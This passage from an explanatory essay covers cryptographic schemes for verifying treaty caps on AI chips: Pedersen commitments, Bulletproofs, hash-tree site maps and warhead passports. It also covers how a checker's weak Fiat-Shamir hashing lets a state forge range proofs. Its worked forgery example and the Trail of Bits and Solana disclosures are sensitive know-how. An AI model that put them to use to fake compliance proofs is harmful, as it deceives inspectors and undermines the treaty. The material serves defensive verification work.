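The inspectors can commit to their own count instead, and the operator can then prove that the two hidden numbers are close. In the toy group, a site has committed to 12 chips, and an inspector counts 13.

1. The inspector picks a blinding factor, say 9, computes a commitment to 13, signs it, and tells the operator both numbers.
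2. Anyone can divide the site's commitment by the inspector's, which gives a commitment to the difference.
3. Anyone can multiply the result by g^2, which adds the tolerance of 2 chips.
4. The operator, who knows both blinding factors, proves that the result contains a number from 0 to 3.

| | Number inside | Blinding factor | Value modulo 607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's commitment | 12 | 5 | 242 |
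| Inspector's commitment | 13 | 9 | 498 |
| Quotient | −1 | 97 | 137 |
| Quotient times g^2 = 454 | 1 | 97 | 284 |

The proof shows that the committed count is at most 2 below and at most 1 above the inspector's count. Other governments see 242, 498 and the proof, but neither count. The inspector knows only the 13 chips she counted.

At a real site, an 8-bit proof with a tolerance of 128 would accept any committed count from 128 below the inspector's figure to 127 above it. A state could then hide 128 chips at each of its five sites, or 640 in all. To account for these, the parties can divide D by g^640 before the state proves that the value committed in the result is in range. An honest state still passes, and its adjusted commitment holds 13,610.

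An operator with too many chips might move some out before the inspectors arrive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides monitor the portals through which goods enter and leave a data centre, and that inspectors install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips. They rate joint portal monitoring as feasible within two years.

Inspectors can also use serial numbers. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector asks for a particular chip and checks the number burned into it to confirm that the owner still has it. For a cap, it is more useful for the inspector to pick a chip on the floor and check whether it is on the list. Each facility could publish a single hash that fixes its whole list of serial numbers. To show that a chip is on a list of 96,000, the operator would reveal that chip's entry and 17 other hashes, and the inspector would learn nothing about the remaining entries.

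### Counts that chip makers sign

Committed arrivals are much stronger evidence if the chip maker commits to them. The maker chooses a blinding factor, commits to the 3,000 chips it has delivered to facility 5, signs the commitment together with the date and the buyer's name, and gives the buyer the opening. The verifier accepts only signed arrivals. Like HashWires, the method relies on an honest issuer, but a maker has less reason than the state to understate a delivery.

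Signed deliveries also give a check on the state's whole stock. The verifier multiplies all the makers' commitments for one country and divides by the retirements and the declared counts. The result is a commitment to the number of chips that nobody can account for:

| | Honest state | State with three hidden sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered, signed by makers | 215,000 | 239,000 |
| Retired | 29,000 | 29,000 |
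| Declared at the five facilities | 185,750 | 185,750 |
| Unexplained | 250 | 24,250 |

The state then has to prove that the unexplained number lies between 0 and 1,023, a range that allows for losses and errors. The honest state can do this without revealing its deliveries or its stock. The state with 8,000 chips at each of three hidden sites can't, unless it falsely claims to have retired 24,000 chips. Inspectors therefore need to see retired chips destroyed.

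International inspectors already check nuclear material in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors regularly verify these accounts with on-site measurements.

A maker could still leave a delivery out of its signed records. If the maker also commits to its total output, anyone can check that the deliveries to all customers add up to that total, using the same method that checks whether a hidden payment balances. Somebody must then verify the output at the factory. Shavit proposes following the chips from the factory through cutting and packaging to the first owner. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. A directory would then record who owns each chip and need updating whenever a chip changes hands.

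This works best for new chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might not be able to locate many of them. Makers may have records of the original sales, but not always of resales.

### A sealed map of every site

Arms-control researchers faced the problem of secret declarations before anyone proposed capping AI chips. In talks about North Korea's nuclear weapons, the United States wanted a complete list of sites and stocks. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the full list at the start and reveal it piece by piece.

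The declaring state builds a hash tree, in which each leaf is the hash of some data. A computer hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. The state publishes only the root. It can later reveal the data behind any one leaf, along with the few hashes needed to recompute the root, while the data behind the other leaves stays hidden.

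In this design the leaves stand for places on a map:

1. Lay a grid over the country, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which is a little over a mile north to south and a little under a mile east to west. A rectangle around North Korea spans 7 degrees by 6, so it has 420 × 360 = 151,200 grid points.
2. Write each point's two coordinates as binary numbers of nine digits. Joined together, they give an 18-digit key, which is the path from the root to that point's leaf.
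3. Put a commitment in every leaf. If there is a site, the commitment covers the data about it, and if there is none, it records that. Estimates of the number of sites range from 100 to 200, so nearly all the leaves are empty.

Revealing one point requires 18 other hashes, or 576 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. Each site's data comes in layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and the hash of an inner layer, which lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal the outer layer during negotiations and the inner one just before an inspection. The outer layer also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

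Philippe and colleagues expect the inspected state to prefer to set the order of visits, though inspectors would gain more confidence by picking sites at random. They also let the other side challenge the list. If American satellites spot a suspicious building, the United States sends its coordinates, and North Korea has to reveal the contents of the leaf for that point. If the site is on the list, the two sides plan a later inspection. If it isn't, inspectors visit to confirm that nothing forbidden is happening there.

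The challenge gives the state a reason to list every site, because it must commit without knowing which sites its rival has already found. It can't add an omitted site later without changing the root.

For later rounds, the state signs each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which binds it to all the earlier ones. But the hashes can't show that a total stays below a limit, because nobody can add the numbers inside them. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), an earlier proposal for warhead stocks, suggested confirming numerical limits through inspections. The host would reveal selected entries and inspectors would compare them with the actual stock at the site, without attaching tags to the warheads.

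### Passports for warheads

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) tracks individual weapons instead of sites. Each warhead has a "passport" that gains an entry whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead. The entry records the time, place, status, operation and personnel, and the identifiers of parts that need regular replacement. The owner hashes these fields into a small tree and sends the root to the other side. Each entry also contains the root of the warhead's previous entry, so changing an old entry would break the chain.

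With each new entry, the owner sends a Groth16 proof that the rules allow it to follow the previous one. The rules come from talks with retired US defence officials who had worked with the American and Russian warhead databases. For example, a transport must take a plausible time for its route, and certain operations may happen only at designated sites. If a blizzard delays a Russian train beyond the permitted time, Russia can't make the normal proof, so it flags an exception and reveals the explanation, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission.

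At agreed intervals, each side may ask the other to reveal selected fields of old entries. If Russia asks about one entry and learns that an American warhead was at the Pantex plant in Texas for maintenance, it can also deduce the warhead's location in the previous entry, because maintenance does not move it.

The two countries don't trust each other's hash functions, so Perry and Zhukov apply an American and a Russian one to everything and join the results. A forger would have to break both. Neither function suits zero-knowledge proofs, so the proofs are slow to generate. On a cloud computer with 64 GB of memory, a 384-byte proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and generate, and 23 milliseconds to check. Perry and Zhukov calculate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would require 22.3 GB of storage. However, generating that many proofs would take about 260 such computers running continuously.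 A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, such as Poseidon, could greatly reduce this work.

The system does not prove that a country's warhead count is under a limit. Each proof compares one entry with the previous one, and none of the rules concerns the count. Perry and Zhukov even want the commitments to hide it. But at the start, each side hands over commitments to all its existing warhead records, and the length of that list would reveal the count unless the side added dummies.

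Negotiators could add a cap with Pedersen commitments. Each entry would carry a commitment to 1 if a warhead enters the stock, −1 if someone dismantles it, and 0 otherwise. The Groth16 proof would tie this number to the recorded operation. The product of all these commitments would be a commitment to the net change in the stock, and the cap proof would then work as it does for chips.

Passports for individual chips would take too much computation in this form, because one update for each of the 185,750 chips would take a single computer about 13 years. A count for each site is enough for a cap on the total.

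Perry and Zhukov's most useful idea for chips is to feed the system from the databases that the two militaries already use to manage their warheads. They argue that both sides keep these accurate because an error could mean a lost weapon, and that a second, false database would be risky to maintain because spies or satellites might expose the differences. Chip operators also keep records for their own purposes, and cloud companies log which chips each customer rents for billing. A treaty could require operators to compute their commitments directly from those records. This would deter a company that wanted to cheat alone more than a government that could order companies to keep two sets of books.

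The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the project began, showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Perry and Zhukov report no use of the system between governments.

### A chip count at every grid point

The sealed map can work with a numerical cap if the state replaces the hashes with Pedersen commitments. It publishes one for every grid point, committing to the chip count where there is a data centre and to 0 everywhere else. The commitments are perfectly hiding, so nobody can learn the counts, the number of sites or their locations from them. The cap proof works as before.

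When the verifier challenges an empty point, the state reveals the blinding factor, and the verifier checks that the commitment equals h raised to that factor. If the point has a site, the state can prove that at least one chip is there without revealing the count. It divides the commitment by g and proves that the result commits to a nonnegative number.

Random inspections become harder, because if 200 of the 151,200 points had sites, a random draw would find one only about once in 756 tries. The state could instead publish a second list of, say, 256 commitments, one for each site and the rest containing 0. It would sign with the leftover blinding factor to prove that the list and the map have the same total. Inspectors would draw entries from this list, and for each one the state would either open it to 0 or name the grid point and prove that the entry and that point's commitment contain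 the same count.

The range proof has to cover every grid point, since otherwise the state could put −50,000 chips on an empty mountain. For North Korea's 151,200 points and the headroom, padded to 2^18 = 262,144 numbers of 32 bits each, the costs are roughly these:

| | |
|---|---|
| Commitments | 4.8 MB |
| Length of each vector | 8,388,608 |
| Halving rounds | 23 |
| Aggregated proof | 50 group elements and 5 scalars, 1,760 bytes |
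| Bases that the verifier needs | more than 16 million |

The proof is barely longer than the one for 1,023 facilities, but checking it would take five or six minutes instead of 1.3 seconds, and making it would take perhaps half an hour or more. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so it has around 3.6 million grid points at this spacing. Its proof would be 2,016 bytes, the commitments would be 115 MB, and the check would take about an hour and a half. Several computers could share the work, or the parties could choose a coarser grid. These times and sizes are manageable for a few declarations a year.

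It is less clear that states need to hide the locations. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared those of their nuclear weapon bases. Satellites will find the largest data centres anyway. The grid seems most useful for small sites, and for making the state commit to an answer about every place in the country before anyone asks.

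### Data centres that nobody declares

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that a state can commit to 0 at the grid point of a secret data centre. The proof still passes, and inspectors choosing sites at random will never pick that one. Shavit's sampling has the same weakness. It would catch a very large training run with 90% probability by checking about 60 of an owner's 100,000 chips a year, but only if the inspectors know about all 100,000.

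Baker reports that older nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and inspectors now use tips from national intelligence agencies to choose suspect sites, which they can visit more easily. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version of the system, though few states are known to have tried to cheat under it.

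A secret data centre leaves some traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists infrared images, news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised parts, but says inspections might not find centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. It also suggests checking declared buildings for hidden rooms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that satellites and spies can show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power, but not what the computers do. Not knowing what the computers do matters less here than for most AI agreements, since a cap on chips limits only their number.

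A state with headroom for 14,250 chips has to hide more than that many to break the cap. In one building, they would draw about 14 megawatts. Three sites of 8,000 chips each would also break the cap, and each would draw 8 megawatts, which puts them among the small sites that the satellite classifier in Koopmanschap and Barten's report missed. A state near its cap could therefore break it with sites that satellites are likely to miss. A state far below its cap would have to hide many more chips, which is a reason to set the cap well above what states currently own.

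Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips, which avoids this problem because splitting one large site into three small ones does not reduce the number of chips needed. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could produce sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Ansari judges that a registry tracking chips from manufacture to destruction needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

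Chips could also report where they are. In the method Ansari describes, servers at known locations send messages to a chip and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than a million dollars over several years. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location. A state could also hide chips by disconnecting them, so the method works only if the treaty treats a chip that doesn't reply as missing.

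Supply-chain checks are weakest for a state that makes its own chips, because it can order a domestic company to sign false delivery figures that make the unexplained number look small. Shavit proposes that other countries detect each new chip factory through its purchases of lithography machines, which print the circuits, and that an international consortium require monitoring inside, for example with continuous video of the key machines. That would be a much larger concession than opening a few commitments, and states may refuse it. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, which would leave more factories to watch. If a state refuses monitoring at its factories, its rivals will have to rely on intelligence to judge whether the committed counts are complete.

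## Checking a submitted proof

The verifier's software checks whether the proof about the committed counts is valid, while inspections and delivery records test whether the counts are true. Several verification libraries have accepted forged range proofs because they left part of the statement out of a hash.

### The verifier's steps

A declaration contains the list of facilities with their signed commitments, and one aggregated proof. The verifier can check it in this order:

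1. Derive g, h and the vector bases from the agreed seed (515 bases for the five facilities) and ignore any that the state supplies. A state that knew an exponent linking two bases could prove a false claim.
2. Check that every commitment and every group element in the proof belongs to the group.
3. Compare the facilities with the agreed list. Each site needs one commitment, its operator's signature and a place in the range proof. Leaving out a site lowers the total, and a commitment without a range proof may contain a negative count.
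4. Look for commitments that appear twice, in this round or an earlier one. Two sites with the same commitment may be one record that the state shows to two inspectors. A commitment that matches last year's suggests that the operator copied it instead of counting again.
5. Divide g^K by the product of the commitments to get D, and ignore any D in the file.
6. Check that the proof uses the treaty's bit length, and that the sum of the counts and the headroom cannot wrap around.
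7. Rebuild the challenges by hashing the cap, the bit length, the list and the prover's messages in the agreed order. Reject a challenge of 0, because the verifier has to divide by some of them.
8. Verify the two equations. One ties t̂ to the commitments, and the other ties the folded vectors to A and S.
9. Archive the declaration with the seed, the software version and the signed result. An inspector who opens a commitment three years later needs the original to compare it with.

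Programmers can easily forget the group check, because an honest state's elements always pass it. The toy group contains only 101 of the numbers from 1 to 606. It excludes 365, which is 607 − 242, so no count and blinding factor open 365. But 365² and 242² both leave remainder 292 when divided by 607, so 365 can replace 242 wherever an equation raises it to an even power. To catch such numbers, the verifier raises each element to the power 101. The result is 1 for members of the group and 606 for 365. Some elliptic curves also have points outside the group, and software has to reject them when it reads the file.

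### What a failed check shows

A failed check shows that the file does not prove the claim, but the state may still be under its cap. In the toy proof, the equation fails if a clerk copies t̂ as 27 instead of 26, even though the state is 11 chips under its cap. An old software version, a date in the wrong format or an operator replacing its commitment at the last minute would also make the check fail.

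A state that is over its cap cannot make a valid proof, and it would have little reason to submit an invalid one unless it wanted to blame the software and gain time. The verifier can't tell from the file whether a failure is deliberate or a real software error. A treaty could therefore allow, say, ten days for a corrected submission and treat a further failure like a missing declaration, which would entitle inspectors to visit. If a hostile verifier falsely reported a failure, any government could show this by running the same check on the same file. The declaring state can also run the check before submitting the proof.

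A corrected submission needs fresh random noise, even if only the date was wrong. Correcting the date changes the challenges, and answering two sets of challenges with the same noise can expose the counts.

### A hash that leaves out the commitments

The most dangerous mistake in a checker is a challenge hash that omits part of the statement. In a Bulletproof for one number, the commitment V appears in a single equation:

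g^t̂ · h^(τ_x) = V^(z²) · g^δ · T_1^x · T_2^(x²).

If the software hashes A, S, T_1 and T_2 but leaves out V, the prover can learn all the challenges and then choose V to make the equation hold.

The toy proof for the headroom of 11 shows how. It had D = 549 as V, the challenges z = 2 and x = 3, and T_1 = 155. A cheating state takes this proof and divides T_1 by g, which gives 562. Suppose the challenges happen to be the same. The factor T_1^x is now too small by a factor of g^3, and the state has to make up for this in V, which the equation raises to the power 4. Since 4 × 26 = 104, which is 3 modulo 101, the state multiplies 549 by g^26 = 69 and publishes V = 247.

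The right side is now 182 × 454 × 532 × 451, where 182 is the remainder of 247^4 and 532 is the remainder of 562^3. The product still leaves the remainder 552, and the left side has not changed, so the verifier accepts 247 as a commitment to a number from 0 to 15. In fact it is a commitment to 11 + 26 = 37. If the hash included V, replacing 549 with 247 would change every challenge, and the state would have to start the proof again.

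Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* (2022) describes this forgery and notes that the forger cannot choose the number inside V, because it depends on x and z. In a group of the size used in practice, that number will be random and about 76 digits long.

### Whether the forgery helps a state under a cap

A state with 300,000 chips under a cap of 200,000 would find it hard to hide the excess with a random count. Suppose each number has a separate proof, and the state adds an invented site with a forged commitment. The headroom then also becomes random, and it has to fall in the 32-bit range. In a group with 2^252 elements, the state would need about 2^220 attempts to achieve this.

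Forgery is easier with more invented sites. The state can prepare a long list of forged commitments for each site, then search for a combination, one from each list, whose counts add up to the amount it needs. Trail of Bits suggests using Wagner's k-sum algorithm, a fast method for such searches. With 32 invented sites, the search would take roughly 2^47 steps, few enough for a government to carry out.

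An aggregated proof removes even this obstacle. Take the toy state with 25 and 27 chips under a cap of 50. It makes a proof as though all its counts and its headroom were 0, and learns that z is 2. Then it commits honestly to 25 and 27 and adds an invented site with a chips, so its headroom is −2 − a. The equation holds if the numbers, multiplied by their powers of z, add up to 0 modulo 101:

4 × 25 + 8 × 27 + 16 × a + 32 × (−2 − a) = 0.

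The solution is a = 41, which makes the headroom −43, or 58 modulo 101. The sum is 100 + 216 + 656 + 1,856 = 2,828, which is 28 × 101. The five-bit proof passes even though neither 41 nor 58 fits in five bits.

As with a negative count, inspectors would discover the fraud only by opening the invented site's commitment, which in a large group would contain a number of about 76 digits. A state with a hundred real sites might not need to invent one, because it could shift each true count by ten chips or so. Standard lattice methods would probably find shifts that balance the equation, and every opened commitment would then contain a number close to the inspectors' own count.

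### The 2022 disclosure

The mistake disclosed in 2022 came from the Bulletproofs paper itself, which had recommended hashing only A and S to get y. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) lists seven affected libraries across several proof systems. Three implemented Bulletproofs: ING Bank's zkrp, SECBIT Labs' ckb-zkp and a library by the company Adjoint. Trail of Bits warned the developers on 18 March 2022. By 12 April, four had patched their code and ING Bank had deleted its library, but Trail of Bits could not reach SECBIT Labs or Adjoint.

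Bünz and colleagues corrected the paper that month. MITRE's *CVE-2022-29566* (2022), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, attributes the flaw to the paper.

In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 such flaws in 12 proof systems. One was in Incognito Chain, a payment network that had used aggregated Bulletproofs since November 2019. Aggregation would have let an attacker choose the forged amounts and so create unlimited money. The developers fixed the flaw within a week of being warned in April 2023.

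Dao and colleagues stress that forged proofs look exactly like honest ones, so nobody can find them by searching an archive. Unlike a payment network, an inspectorate could ask each state to prove its old commitments again with corrected software. An honest state that had kept its blinding factors could do this, but a forger couldn't.

### The 2025 flaws in Solana's proof program

A program called ZK ElGamal Proof checks the proofs in Solana's hidden payments. In 2025 researchers found two flaws in the program's hashing.

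On 16 April an independent researcher reported that he could make the program accept proofs of false claims. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025), the program left some algebraic components out of the hash. For tokens that used the hidden-payment feature, an attacker could have created unlimited amounts or withdrawn them from any account. While distributing the patch, engineers found a similar problem elsewhere in the code and needed a second patch. Two days after the report, most of the network had installed both. The foundation knows of no exploit.

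On 10 June a researcher from zkSecurity reported another flaw. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* locates the flaw in the proof that a hidden fee is correct. The fee must equal either a percentage of the payment or a fixed maximum, and the proof hides which one applies. The proof works like the simple ring signature for a binary digit, in which the prover fabricates a record for the false alternative and so chooses one of the challenges itself.

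The program combined three equations into one, with the weights 1, w and w² for a random w. It computed w as a hash but left the prover's chosen challenge out of the hash. A cheating prover could therefore learn w first and then pick a challenge that made the errors in the three equations cancel out. Adding one line of code fixed the flaw.

This time Solana switched off hidden payments the next day and disabled the whole proof program on 19 June. The Solana Foundation reports that the exposure was minimal. Several large stablecoins had prepared the feature but had not activated it for their users, and no real value was moving through it. Again, no exploit is known. zkSecurity adds that fraud would have been detectable, because the receiver and an authority can decrypt the amounts. Under a chip cap, though, nobody outside the state could decrypt the counts.

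An inspectorate that merges equations to save time can avoid the June flaw by drawing w from its own random number generator after it receives the file, so that the state can't adapt its answers to w. Computers on a blockchain can't easily do this, because they all have to run the same calculation and reach the same result.

### Old proofs and other states' proofs

A correctly hashed proof can still mislead if someone reuses it on another occasion. Suppose a state is 14,250 chips below its cap in January and buys 30,000 more by July. In July it could resubmit its January commitments and proof with a new date, and every verification equation would still hold.

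Hashing the state's name and the date, the defence against copying another state's proof, stops this too. The hash should also cover the cap and a random value from the inspectorate:

| Hash input | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name of the state | submitting another state's proof |
| Date of the round | submitting an old proof |
| Cap | submitting a proof made for a different limit |
| Inspectorate's random value | preparing the proof before the round opens |

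If someone changes any of these, the verifier computes different challenges and the equations fail. *SilentLedger* (2025), a design for auditing private payments, binds its proofs to messages in a similar way, using what is known as a "signature of knowledge". *VRMaaS* (2026), which lets customers check the work of a remote service that scores AI outputs, hashes identifiers for the request, the verifier and the configuration before drawing any challenge.

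The random value is useful because a state knows the date of the next round long beforehand and could otherwise prepare its proof early. It also leaves a cheating state less time to try many proofs in private. Two rival states can produce the value together. Each publishes the hash of a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the verifier hashes the two together. Neither state can control the result, but the treaty needs a rule for a state that refuses to reveal its number.

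But the random value shows only when the state made the proof, not when it counted its chips. The state could make a fresh proof about its January commitments. The search for repeated commitments would catch this, unless the state recommitted to the January counts with new blinding factors. That would be an ordinary false declaration, which only inspectors can detect.

The format of the hash input also matters. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov list ambiguous encoding as one of five kinds of hashing error. If software joins the entries without separators, site 4 with serial number 17 and site 41 with serial number 7 both become "417". Giving every field a fixed length prevents this.

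### Software that rival states can trust

Each state can build its own checker from the same written specification, and both states can run both checkers on every declaration. A coding error in one checker is likely to show up quickly, because a checker that leaves an item out of the hash computes different challenges and rejects honest proofs that the other accepts.

Separate programs do not protect against a mistake in the specification. Different companies wrote the three Bulletproofs libraries in the 2022 disclosure, and all three repeated the error in the paper. A treaty's technical annex should therefore list every hash input in order, down to the byte, and cryptographers from both states should review it before anyone writes code.

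Shared test vectors are examples with known correct results. Trail of Bits thinks they could more or less eliminate hashing errors but doubts that anyone will produce them for every proof system, though a treaty needs them for only one. The vectors should include the intermediate challenges as well as the final result. They should also include plenty of declarations that a checker must reject, such as ones with a count of −10, a repeated commitment, last year's date or an element like 365, because valid examples alone would not expose a checker that skips a step.

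Tools can help programmers include every required input in the hash. Dao and colleagues note that Merlin, a library that collects a proof's messages and derives the challenges from them, does not detect a missing input. Their alternative, Decree, requires the programmer to first declare all the inputs and their order, and it reports an error if one is missing or appears twice.

Trail of Bits found that most of the groups whose libraries hashed correctly had also had their code audited. Audits still miss flaws. Solana's program had passed one before April 2025, and the June flaw was found after three security firms had reviewed the April patches.

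Solana then commissioned more reviews. Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) reports on a contest in which outside researchers looked for bugs, with a prize pool of $203,500 according to Solana Compass. They found none of high or medium severity. A four-week audit by zkSecurity that autumn, which included the code for the halving argument in Bulletproofs, also found no serious flaws. Solana switched the program back on in 2026, after more than a year offline. Two rival states could run a similar contest on their checkers and pay for every flaw found, since neither would want to rely on a program that the other's experts could fool.

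Formal verification goes further than testing. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a protocol or program meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. Researchers have done this for parts of other proof systems. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) covers sumcheck, a method many modern systems use to check long sums. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers part of GKR, a system for proving the results of large calculations.

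The GKR paper assumes that a live verifier picks the challenges, and it does not analyze the hashing. A Bulletproofs verification with the same limits would have missed the 2022 error. The GKR paper also cites Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, who showed that for any hash function somebody can design a calculation for which the hashed version of GKR accepts a false result. Their attack needs a calculation built around the hash function, which a prover cannot choose in a range proof about chip counts because the treaty fixes the statement.

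Bulletproofs has independent implementations in several languages, some of them audited, but machine-checked proofs that a complete implementation is correct are hard to find. Two governments that wanted such a proof would probably have to pay for it. They could limit the work to the verifier, which handles no secrets and is simpler than the prover. A correct verifier protects the inspectorate whatever program the declaring state uses to make its proofs. That state still has to test its own prover, since weak random numbers could reveal its counts, but it can do that without showing the code to anyone.
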